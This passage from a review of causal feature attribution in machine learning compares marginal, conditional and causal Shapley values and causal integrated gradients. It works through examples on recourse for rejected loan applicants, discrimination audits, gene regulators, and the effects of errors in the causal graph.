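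Conditional values did better here because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Suppose that genes A and B are almost identical, only A affects the response, and the Lasso happens to keep B. Marginal values then give A no credit, while conditional values split the credit between A and B. If the Lasso had kept A instead, splitting the credit would be a mistake, but it would waste only one place on the list. That risk is worth taking for a laboratory that can test both genes.

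But the advantage depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over similar genes, marginal values worked about as well as conditional values had for the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

The experiment also counts only direct causes as correct. If a gene outside the 40 controlled one of the 40, changing it would change the simulated response, but ranking it highly would still count as an error. The result therefore supports spreading credit among similar genes when the model has dropped some of them, but it does not support crediting a gene for influence it has only through other genes.

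Both experiments do more to illustrate than to test the claim that the choice depends on the purpose. Once someone has turned a purpose into a measure, the better rule may follow almost by arithmetic, but whether the measure fits the purpose remains open.

Chen and colleagues also suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, but we would still have to decide which variable comes first. In the chain, we can keep the season and replace the temperature with its own variation U. The model becomes x1 + 2U, and every rule gives 2 units to the season and 4 to U. We could also keep the temperature and replace the season with the part of it that the temperature doesn't predict. If the variables are normally distributed, that part is independent of the temperature, the model is still 2 x2, and every rule gives all 6 units to the temperature.

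### What a rejected applicant should change

People who have been refused a loan usually care more about getting the loan than about how much each feature contributed to the refusal. *Algorithmic recourse* means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Counterfactual explanations are often used to suggest such actions. They describe the most similar applicant whom the model would accept, and the refused applicant is supposed to change whatever differs.

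Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that an action in the world also changes its effects. In one of their examples, farmers choose where to plant rice to get a higher yield. A model might predict a better yield at a higher altitude with everything else equal. But each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about one degree, and the colder air could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs a counterfactual explanation lists will, in general, produce the full set of input values it describes only if those inputs do not influence any others.

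Beckers later used their loan example, in which the score is income plus five times savings and the bank requires a score of $225,000. The rejected applicant has an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, for a score of $200,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough because people save 30% of their income. If savings stayed fixed, the applicant would need a raise of $25,000.

The applicant could also put another $5,000 into savings. Existing methods recommended this because it was the smallest change to a single input. Karimi and colleagues measure a change relative to how widely the input varies, and by that measure the deposit is about twice as large a change as the raise. Acting on the source therefore requires a smaller change here. This result depends on the measure, though, and an applicant whose parents would give them the money might prefer the deposit.

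How would an attribution describe this applicant? In the simulated population that Karimi and colleagues use, the average income is $100,000 and average savings are $30,000, so the average score is $250,000. The applicant is $50,000 below it. The Shapley values divide that shortfall as follows:

| Shapley values | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −25,000 | −25,000 |
| Causal, all orders | −43,750 | −6,250 |
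| Causal, causes first | −62,500 | +12,500 |

The last row is positive for savings because the applicant has saved $2,500 more than people with that income usually do. This is a fair description of the applicant's history but poor advice, since it could suggest that saving more isn't worthwhile, when another $5,000 would get the loan.

The applicant needs the total effect of each action, which none of the rows contains. An extra dollar of income raises the score by $2.50, including the effect of the savings it brings, and an extra dollar of savings raises it by $5. These effects need not add up to a particular total, because the applicant is choosing between actions rather than dividing a fixed amount.

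Suppose the applicant is retired and lives on a fixed pension. The income is still the source, and still accounts for most of the shortfall under two of the three rules, but changing the deposit is the only way to get the loan. Karimi and colleagues therefore sort inputs by what a person can do about them. Some inputs, such as race, cannot change. Others, such as a credit score, change only through their causes, and a third kind, such as a bank balance, can be changed directly. An input that is the source may belong to any of these groups.

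They also tried their method on German credit records, with sex, age, loan amount and repayment period as inputs. The model had classified a 32-year-old man as a risky borrower. The advice based on a counterfactual explanation was to wait until he was 38. The new method's advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. By their measure, this required 42% less effort.

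For 50 rejected people, the older kind of advice required on average 39% more effort than the new kind when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The new advice could not have required more effort than the older advice, because the new method minimizes the same measure of effort over a set of actions that includes the older advice. But the experiment shows that the difference can be large.

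### Improving the prediction or the person's situation

An action can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome being predicted. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms and may get in, but is just as infectious as before. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the risk of having Covid. The paper calls a favourable prediction *acceptance* and a favourable change in the real outcome *improvement*.

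The recourse method of Karimi and colleagues accounts for how inputs influence each other, but not for how they relate to the outcome, so it will recommend cough drops if they are cheap. An explanation that names a cause of the prediction can therefore mislead someone who wants to affect the outcome. Do-Shapley values avoid this mistake because they give symptoms no credit for the disease.

König and colleagues tested three kinds of advice on simulated job applicants. Experience and education made an applicant a skilled programmer, and skill in turn affected the applicant's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model predicted skill from all of these. The table shows what happened to rejected applicants who followed the advice, with a target confidence of 95% for the two causal methods:

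| Advice | Accepted | Became skilled | Accepted by a retrained model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |

The first two methods recommended that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, for example by recording more changes to their code. The third recommended getting a degree or more experience. The enormous difference in effort is partly an assumption, since the researchers set the effort of one step up in education at 50,000 times that of one extra recorded change. Under that assumption, any method designed only to get applicants accepted will recommend polishing the profile.

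Naming causes of the outcome does not guarantee improvement either. In another simulation, every input was a cause of the outcome, so no one could trick the model. Causal recourse still led fewer than half of the applicants to improve, because it aimed for a predicted chance just above the 50% needed for acceptance.

In the skill data, the retrained models learned from the same kind of data as the original. In practice, a company would also retrain its model on applicants who had followed its advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. If many people use a tool that fills their GitHub profiles with automatic changes, the profiles will no longer indicate skill. The next model will then stop using the profiles, and applicants who followed the advice will be rejected again.

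In a simple version of their argument, an outcome Y equals a cause C plus noise, and an effect E equals Y plus noise, with the same variance for both noise terms. The best guess of Y is then the average of C and E, so the model accepts people when C + E is at least 0. Somebody with C = −1 can be accepted by raising E to 1. Once many people do this, E becomes less informative and the model relies more on C. People with a negative C then fail, although their E still meets the old requirement.

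The researchers also simulated college admissions, using a causal model fitted to real students' records, with one cause and one effect of first-year grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed advice to change the effect, but did not change for those who had acted on the cause. As before, the researchers had set the difficulty of each change so that changing the effect was more attractive, and the drop would be smaller if fewer people chose to do so.

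Advice about effects can stop working because people follow it, which is a stronger argument for naming causes than cost alone. The argument applies only to causes of the outcome. If one input causes another but neither influences the outcome, naming the cause is no better than naming the effect.

A rejected person may want to contest the decision instead of changing anything. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue that this requires an explanation that is true to the model. In their example, a person is barred from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would be sound, but it would hide what is wrong with the decision. To object, the person needs to know that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they had come from another country. Marginal values suit this purpose because they show whether the model uses country of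 origin, though a zero doesn't prove that the model is fair.

### Which influences count as discrimination

Auditors looking for discrimination must decide which routes from a source to a prediction are acceptable. The classic example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a slightly higher one after adjusting for department, because women tended to apply to more competitive departments.

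*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable such as the department a *resolving variable* if the protected attribute (here, gender) influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if a causal path runs from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. The definition leaves open which variables are resolving, which is a moral question. Someone who thinks the university steered women towards competitive departments would not accept the department as a resolving variable.

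Frye and colleagues test for unresolved discrimination with asymmetric Shapley values that put the department before gender. They tried this on two simulated sets of admissions data. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men applied to the more competitive department, and test scores were unrelated to gender.

In the fair data, admission depended only on department and test score, and the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. (The formula in the paper's appendix seems to have the departments the wrong way round. With them swapped, one admits about 70% of applicants and the other about 30%, which gives the published rates.) In the unfair data, a referral also helped. Two thirds of men had one, but only a third of women, and the data did not record referrals. The university admitted 64% of men and 36% of women, so the two processes are hard to tell apart from the overall rates.

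In the test, gender's asymmetric value was close to zero for a neural network trained on the fair data and clearly above zero for one trained on the unfair data. Ordinary conditional values cannot distinguish the two cases, because gender is informative about the department in both.

Marginal values might have passed this test too, because a network that had learned the fair process perfectly would not use gender at all, while one trained on the unfair data would use it as a stand-in for the missing referrals. The asymmetric test has a clearer advantage when a model has no gender field, or has learned not to use it, and infers gender from something else.

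The simulation also left out a complication that could mislead the test. Suppose all the women apply to the competitive department, but only men with high scores do, and the other men apply elsewhere. Admission still depends only on department and score. Within the competitive department, all the men now have high scores but only some of the women do, so gender helps to predict who gets in. Gender therefore gets credit whenever it comes before score in the order, although nothing unfair has happened. This is collider bias again, because both gender and score influence the choice of department.

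The problem extends beyond Shapley values. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion that uses only the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination, even when we know which variables are resolving. Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to choose the order of the features, but they calculate the values from the joint distribution, so the theorem applies to their test too. A value above zero for gender is a good reason to investigate an admissions process, but it doesn't establish that the process is unfair.

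Kilbertus and colleagues also consider the opposite default, where every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, such as a person's name. A model is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of its predictions. The right explanation for this purpose credits the source with its total effect. To see why, suppose that in the numerical chain X1 is a score for how typical an applicant's name is of some group, and X2 is an interviewer's rating. Each unit of X1 raises the rating by half a unit because interviewers are biased.

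A developer might simply leave out the name and predict 2 x2. The name then still affects the prediction through the rating. Or the developer might use the name to undo the bias and predict 2 x2 − x1. In that model, setting X1 to 2 lowers the prediction by 2 directly and raises it by 2 through the rating, so the name has no overall effect. For x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the credits for name and rating are:

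| Model | Marginal | Causal, all orders | Causal, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x2, ignores the name | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| 2 x2 − x1, corrects for the name | (−2, 6) | (−1, 5) | (0, 4) |

An auditor who relied on marginal values would clear the biased model and flag the corrected one as biased. Averaging over all orders gives the name credit in both models. Only causal values that put causes before effects give the name zero credit in the model where it has no overall effect. But an auditor who wants to know whether the software processes names at all, perhaps because a law forbids doing so, would need the marginal values.

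Newer audits also differ in whether they allow for legitimate inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes one that removes from a ranking whatever legitimate inputs can explain, then tests whether the rest still depends on a person's group. Another trains a classifier to guess the group from the Shapley values of the predictions, and reports unequal treatment if the guesses are better than chance. In the fair admissions data, the classifier could tell from the department's Shapley value which department an applicant chose, and so guess the applicant's gender correctly 80% of the time. The second audit would therefore report unequal treatment, while the first would not if the auditor had listed the department as legitimate.

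### Choosing among causes in order to understand

Some people don't plan to act on a prediction or challenge it and only want to know why it came out as it did. For Lewis, any information about an event's causal history helps to explain it. The causal history of a busy day includes summer, warm weather and the tilt of the Earth's axis. On this view, naming either the source or its effect can be a correct explanation, so something else has to determine which is better.

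Often, that is the comparison the person has in mind. As Lee and colleagues point out, "Why did the US economy grow by 2%?" has one answer if we expected 5%, and another if we are thinking of countries whose economies shrank. In the chain, three comparisons give three answers:

| Compared with | Its prediction | Difference | What accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| an average day of the year | 0 | 6 | the season (2) and the day's own warmth (4) |
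| a typical day at that time of year | 2 | 4 | the day's own warmth |
| a day just as warm for its season, at an average time of year | 4 | 2 | the season |

Stating the comparison settles much of the dispute without a new theory of how to assign credit. In the second row, the season is the same on both days, so every rule credits the temperature with all 4 units. The rules still disagree about the other two rows because the 2 units from the season reach the model through the temperature.

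The preference for unusual causes comes from norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. Lee and colleagues quote a passage in which a cause must be something that "could easily have been otherwise". A hot spell in July meets this condition, but July itself doesn't because it comes every year. The condition therefore favours the temperature's own variation over the variation due to the time of year. It doesn't generally favour the source, because a source can be the most ordinary factor involved.

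Another idea from philosophy is proportionality, the principle that a cause should be just specific enough for its effect. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's redness explains the peck better than its specific shade does, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. James Woodward has developed the idea in terms of interventions, so that we can tell from a good cause which changes would alter the effect and which would not.

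Yablo's example compares two descriptions of one cause rather than two steps in a causal chain. If we extend it to the model that predicts high rentals exactly when the day is warm, it favours "it was warm" over "it was summer", for the same reason that Cooper and Amgoud's comparison of coverage does.

Psychologists have studied which explanations people prefer, mostly by asking them to compare simple and complicated ones. *Inside Ockham's Razor* describes a typical task, in which a clock has two faults. One misplaced part could have caused both, or worn gears could have caused one and a winding problem the other. Participants say which explanation is best, most satisfying or most probable. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation and found, in four experiments, that people prefer simpler explanations when everything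 else is equal.

When one cause in an explanation produces another, the causes can be counted in more than one way. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compared counting every cause with counting only root causes, which the explanation itself leaves unexplained. In four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer root causes. Evidence that a more complex explanation was more probable weakened this preference but didn't eliminate it.

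For the busy summer day, the two counts differ as follows:

| Explanation | All causes | Unexplained causes |
|---|---|---|
| It was warm. | 1 | 1 |
| It was summer, which made it warm. | 2 | 1 |
| It was summer, and it was warm even for summer. | 3 | 2 |

If people count only unexplained causes, they should not mind an explanation that names both the temperature and the season, as long as it connects them. This is some support for naming both, but it does not show that people want to give all the credit to the root cause. The experiments compared explanations with different numbers of root causes and did not measure how people divide credit along a causal chain.

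The preference for simple explanations also depends on the causal structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each read a simple and a complex explanation. They strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain. They preferred one cause only modestly when the alternative was two causes that together produced a single effect, and under a third structure they preferred the complex explanation. Real predictions often depend on several inputs that jointly produce one output, which is closer to the second case.

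Work on sequences of events bears more directly on how to divide credit. Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that people credit each event with how much it changes the probability of the outcome, given what has already happened. Asymmetric Shapley values with causes first divide credit for predictions in the same way. For example, two people might each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. The first toss leaves the chance of winning at one half, and the second determines the outcome. If the coins don't match, people tend to blame whoever tossed second. Heskes and colleagues presented this division as a flaw, using an example where the second input gets all the credit for XOR. Spellman's account suggests that many people would find it natural when the inputs actually occur one after the other.

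Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton studied causal chains that included both deliberate actions and physical events. People tended to pick the deliberate action as the explanation, and probabilities alone did not account for this. If somebody starts a fire that spreads in a strong wind, for example, people tend to name the person rather than the wind. Shapley values can't reflect this preference because they are calculated the same way for actions and physical events. In the loan example, a decision to spend savings might seem a better explanation than a low salary, regardless of their Shapley values.

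These experiments all used events, such as broken clocks, lost prizes and fires, whose causes the participants already knew or could easily imagine. The psychological evidence therefore supports causal attributions for readers who are asking about the event. But someone reading an explanation of a model's prediction may be asking about the software, in which case naming the event's root cause would be the wrong answer. We would need to test people on explanations of models before applying the evidence to those questions.

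## Where the causal graph comes from and what errors in it do

To use any method that credits the source variable, we first have to know which variable that is. Seasons clearly cause temperatures, but for two genes, or for a patient's weight and sleep, the direction may be unknown, and we often cannot determine it from the data.

### Why a correlation does not show its direction

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) lists the possible reasons for a correlation between X and Y. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. For example, countries with more storks have more births, probably because larger countries have more of both. The choice of cases can also create a correlation. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with a good battery tend to have a broken starter, although neither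 part affects the other.

Even if the only possibilities are "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", both can fit the data equally well. In the numerical chain, suppose the season and the temperature's own variation are normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 3. The temperature then has a variance of 0.25 × 4 + 3 = 4. The best guess of the temperature is half the season, which leaves a variance of 3 unexplained. The best guess of the season is half the temperature, which also leaves a variance of 3. In both directions, the unexplained part is independent of the variable we started from, so no amount of data on these two variables could show which is the cause.

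Additional assumptions can show which variable is the cause. The most common is additive noise, meaning that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a proof that, under this assumption, the direction is ambiguous in only five classes of cases, one of which is a linear relation with normal distributions.

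The noise can show the causal direction. Suppose that the season and the temperature's own variation are each spread evenly between −4 and 4. In any season, temperatures then cover a range of 8 around their seasonal average. The range of possible seasons, however, depends on the temperature. A temperature of 0 can occur in any season, but the highest possible temperature, 6, occurs only when the season is 4. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls such a pattern a "statistical footprint" of the causal direction.

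The assumption is strong for weather, because temperatures may not vary equally in every season. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) considers additive noise natural when the variation comes from measuring an otherwise exact relation. Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 100 real pairs, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods found the right direction 63% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. An attribution that relied on this method would often credit the wrong variable.

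More variables can help determine which way the arrows point. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both are related to blood glucose. If there are no hidden causes, both arrows must point into glucose, making it a collider, since any other arrangement would make breakfast and diabetes correlated. The bike example has no collider. Once we know the temperature, knowing the season doesn't help predict rentals, but this would also be true if temperature caused both season and rentals.

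*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) explains that tests of this kind identify only a Markov equivalence class, a group of graphs that have the same links and colliders but whose other arrows may point either way. The paper's method for advising rejected applicants treats every graph in the class as a candidate. An attribution could do the same and report a range of credit. For the season in our chain, that range would be 0 to 2 under the root-cause pattern.

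### From a rough order to a full graph

A user who knows something about the subject can supply the causal direction. Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial order, such as "the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather". For the bike model's seven inputs, Jullum and colleagues count 128 possible sets of known inputs, of which 20 respect this order.

For causal Shapley values, Heskes and colleagues also ask why the inputs within each group are correlated. The user chooses between a hidden common cause and mutual influence. The result is a causal chain graph, which has arrows between groups but no arrows within them. Their Theorem 1 turns an intervention in such a graph into ordinary conditional probabilities:

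P(X_R | do(x_S)) = Π P(X_τR | values of the groups that cause τ, k_τ)

Here S contains the inputs set by intervention and R contains the rest. The product runs over all groups τ, and X_τR denotes the members of τ in R. If the members of τ influence one another, k_τ contains the values of those in S; if they share a hidden common cause, k_τ is empty.

Suppose we set only the temperature and need to choose a humidity. We first draw a date, ignoring the temperature, because the weather does not influence the date. We then draw a humidity typical for both the date and the temperature if the weather inputs influence one another, or for the date alone if a hidden factor causes their correlation.

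The formula samples the remaining members of a group jointly, but the pseudocode in the supplement samples them independently when the group has a hidden common cause. Sampling independently loses their correlations with each other and can change the attributions of a nonlinear model.

A chain graph also can't represent a correlation that is partly causal. In the earlier example where X1 caused only 0.2 of the slope of 0.5, the correct causal values were (0.4, 5.6). A chain graph that puts X1 first gives (1, 5), and one that puts both features in a group with a hidden common cause gives (0, 6).

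*CAGE* (2024) uses the same kind of graph to measure the importance of inputs over a whole data set. Other methods, such as Shapley Flow and the one in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, need every arrow. Parafita and colleagues also let the user mark a hidden common cause of two variables without describing its distribution. But even a correct graph would not give us the 0.4, because we cannot tell from the data how much of the slope is causal. Sarpong and Commey count hidden common causes among the open problems of attribution.

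### Learning the graph from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid the need for an expert. Their method has five steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, including the outcome. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once we know some of the others. It then finds the colliders and works out which other arrows follow from them.
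2. A second algorithm, IDA, considers all the graphs that remain possible and estimates the strength of each arrow by regression.
3. The method calculates Shapley values by intervention. It draws each unknown input from a normal distribution around the value that its causes predict.
4. It multiplies each input's Shapley value by γ(i) = |W(i)| / Σ|W(j)|. To get W(i), it multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each path from the input to the outcome and adds up the paths.
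5. It rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Suppose the first two steps have found the right graph for the chain, where the model is 2 x2, the season is 2 and the temperature is 3. The third step gives the causal Shapley values, (1, 5). The season's effect on the outcome is 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit and the temperature's is 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Applying the weights and rescaling gives an attribution of about (0.55, 5.45). The season loses almost half of its credit because its effect is weaker, although its Shapley value already reflected that.

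The weights also depend on the units of measurement. If we record the temperature in units a tenth as large, the reading becomes 30 and the model becomes 0.2 x2. The temperature's effect per unit is now 0.2, while the season's is still 1, so the weights become 5/6 for the season and 1/6 for the temperature. The attribution becomes (3, 3). Putting the inputs on a common scale would prevent this, but the published formulas do not do so.

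Ng and colleagues write that their method keeps three properties of SHAP that together imply Shapley's four axioms. The method cannot satisfy all four, because only ordinary Shapley values do and its reweighting changes them. Its last step enforces efficiency, but the method does not preserve symmetry or linearity.

If two independent inputs have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and a model uses only the first, that input gets a credit of 1. Adding a term to the model that contributes 1 through the second input lowers the first input's credit to 2/3 and gives the second 4/3, although the first still adds exactly 1 in every order. This also violates consistency, one of the three properties, which Ng and colleagues prove only for the values before rescaling. Rescaling can also be impossible. With the same weights, Shapley values of 2 and −1 become 2/3 and −2/3, which sum to 0, so no factor can make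 them add up to 1.

In their first simulation, smoking and stress raise both the risk of lung cancer and coffee consumption, but coffee has no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP gave smoking 3.24 and coffee 1.95. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35 and coffee zero, close to what SHAP gave when the researchers left coffee out. Giving coffee zero is right in an explanation of cancer. But Kernel SHAP credits only inputs that the model uses, so the model must have used coffee, and an explanation of its prediction should not give coffee zero.

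In a second simulation, sleep affected heart disease only through body mass index. Sleep's attribution was 3.64 in the benchmark, 2.24 with Causal SHAP and 0.32 with Kernel SHAP. Both simulated graphs contain colliders that let the PC algorithm determine the direction of every arrow. The algorithm would find no colliders in the bike chain, so it would leave those links without a direction.

Using real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, Ng and colleagues added inputs to a model from most to least important and measured the chance that it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first data set, compared with 0.8589 for conditional values, and 0.6271 on the second, compared with 0.6263 for Kernel SHAP. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences are weak evidence that Causal SHAP is better. A method can also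 score well on this test by ranking predictive inputs highly, whether or not they cause the disease.

### Routing a gradient through the graph

*Causal Integrated Gradients*, by Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, takes the graph as given and aims at models with thousands of inputs. It builds on integrated gradients, a method from 2017 that moves all inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. At each point, the method multiplies the model's slope with respect to an input by that input's movement, and adds up the results:

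R(i) = ∫ (∂F/∂x_i) (dx_i/dα) dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The credits add up to F at the actual input minus F at the baseline. In the chain, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 0 for the season and 2 for the temperature. The temperature moves from 0 to 3, so the attribution is (0, 6), which is the direct pattern.

The causal version writes each input as x_j = c_j(its causes) + h_j, where c_j is the value that its causes predict and h_j is its own variation. The input's movement then has two parts, and the method credits each part where it came from:

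direct(i) = ∫ (∂F/∂x_i) (∂h_i/∂α) dα

indirect(i) = Σ_j ∫ (∂F/∂x_j) (∂c_j/∂x_i) (dx_i/dα) dα

The temperature's own variation moves from 0 to 2, so its direct credit is 2 × 2 = 4. The season moves from 0 to 2, and each unit raises the temperature by 0.5, so the season's indirect credit is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. This gives the root-cause pattern, (2, 4).

This breaks the dummy axiom because the season gets credit even though the model never uses it. Michiels and colleagues break the axiom deliberately, and describe their method as true to the data and unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

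The basic formula follows only one arrow between inputs. If a logger copies the temperature and the model reads the logger, the temperature gets all 6 units and the season gets none. An extended formula follows two arrows and restores the split of (2, 4). The current software doesn't follow more than two, so the season would lose its credit again if the chain had a second logger.

### Finding the genes that regulate others

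In the simulated test described earlier, causal integrated gradients did slightly better than causal Shapley values for inputs without causes. This is partly because the root-cause pattern is designed to give such an input its whole effect. The Shapley values also came from only 10 sampled orders, and from 4 in the largest tests.

The next test used simulated cells with about 2,400 genes. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a core group of these drove the cells' development. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 a perfect one, the method scored 98 at finding the core group, ahead of every other method tested. The test left out causal and conditional Shapley values because they would have taken too long to compute.

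The researchers also asked whether the method simply copies the graph. In each of six stages of development, the method ranked that stage's transcription factors significantly above other genes. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did so in two stages, and ordinary integrated gradients did so in none. But the comparison was with all other genes, so a fixed list with every transcription factor near the top could also pass this test.

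The real data came from blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers immune responses. A network predicted exposure from 6,941 genes. The causal graph came from OmniPath, a database of known interactions. The researchers removed links with weak evidence, then another 399 to break loops, which left 11,737 links.

The causal method ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than the other methods did, with a score two to three times as large. It was worse at finding differentially expressed genes, whose activity clearly differs between exposed and unexposed cells. These genes made up 34% to 52% of its top ten, depending on the cell type, compared with 94% to 100% for DeepSHAP and integrated gradients.

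Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators rarely change much themselves, even when they cause large changes in other genes. This is plausible, and a laboratory looking for regulators might prefer the list from their method. But the graph already places many transcription factors upstream, so a method that moves credit upstream would rank them highly even if some had little to do with interferon. Experiments that switch off the top-ranked genes would be a better test.

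### What a reversed arrow does

Suppose somebody draws the arrow in the chain from temperature to season by mistake. The table gives the credits for season and temperature under both graphs, for the original model and for one that also uses the season:

| Shapley values | 2 x2, right graph | 2 x2, reversed | x1 + 2 x2, right graph | x1 + 2 x2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
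| Conditional, all orders | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (2.25, 5.75) | (2.25, 5.75) |
| Causal, all orders | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (3, 5) | (1.25, 6.75) |
| Causal, causes first | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (4, 4) | (0.5, 7.5) |

Causal integrated gradients give the same numbers as the last row. For the first model, the mistake only reproduces the marginal answer. For the second, it cuts the season's credit from 4 units to half a unit when causes come first. Averaging over all orders halves the error, which is a reason to prefer averaging when the causal direction is uncertain.

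The opposite mistake is to treat an effect as a cause. Suppose X1 is ice-cream sales, which depend on the temperature, X2. Under the correct graph, sales get no credit for 2 x2. If the arrow is reversed, they get 1 unit under causal values averaged over all orders, and 2 units if only orders that put supposed causes first are used.

Someone who wants to credit the root cause, but considers both causal directions equally likely and rules out a hidden common cause, could use conditional values as a compromise. The average of the two attributions in the table's last row is (1, 5) for the first model and (2.25, 5.75) for the second, which exactly matches the conditional values.

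### Missing and false links

Michiels and colleagues deliberately damaged the graph of the simulated cells. The table shows how well the method found the core transcription factors when the changes affected links among them. The score was 97.8 with the correct graph.

| Change | 25% of links | 50% of links | 75% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
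| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed links did the most harm. The same changes among background genes, which play no part in development, hardly mattered. False links probably did little damage because the method estimates each link's strength from the data. The estimate is close to zero when two genes are unrelated.

This protection fails when the two variables are correlated for another reason. If a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnea, a false arrow from obesity to apnea would get the full strength of their correlation. With the numbers from the chain example, obesity would wrongly receive 2 units. Methods that rely on the order of inputs are even less protected, because an arrow of zero strength can still change asymmetric values when inputs interact.

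Leaving a cause out of the graph also leads to errors. In another simulation, removing one of a variable's two causes raised the typical error in the indirect effects from about 29% to between 74% and 79%. The method treats whatever the remaining causes do not predict as the variable's own variation, so the credit for a missing cause goes to its effect. If nobody recorded the season, the temperature would get all 6 units.

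A user who is unsure whether to include a link can therefore include it with little harm if the two variables are otherwise unrelated, but the direction of a strong link needs much more care.

### Computing time, and inputs without a graph

Michiels and colleagues compare how the time for one explanation grows with the number of inputs, d:

| Method | What it needs besides the model | Growth in time |
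|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | nothing | d |
| Causal integrated gradients | a graph and a prediction of each input from its causes | d with few links, d² with many |
| Causal Shapley values, sampled | a graph or partial order and the inputs' distribution | d² |
| Conditional Shapley values, sampled | the inputs' distribution | d³ |
| Exact causal or conditional values | the same as for sampled values | 2^d |

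For the interferon data, causal integrated gradients took 3.8 hours to explain 5,090 cells, including 1.8 hours to learn how the genes depend on each other. A variant that averages over 100 baselines took almost 19 hours on the simulated cells, compared with 29 minutes for a single baseline. Learning a graph can be much faster. For 31 inputs, Causal SHAP took less than 2 seconds to estimate the graph and its causal strengths, and about 6 minutes to compute the Shapley values.

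Images and text rarely come with a graph of their inputs. Neighboring pixels are correlated because they depend on the same object in front of the camera, not because one affects the other. If such hidden causes explain all the correlations between pixels, causal Shapley values are the same as marginal ones, by a theorem of Heskes and colleagues. In that case a causal method adds nothing at the pixel level, and a method that needs no graph, such as ordinary integrated gradients, will do as well. Text is less clear-cut, because a writer's intention influences all the words but earlier words also influence later ones.

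Before asking about causes in an image, someone has to name variables that the image depicts. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, for example, treated a digit and its hue as the causes of a classifier's output. A graph of two named variables is easy to draw and check, but it can't show which pixels the classifier used.
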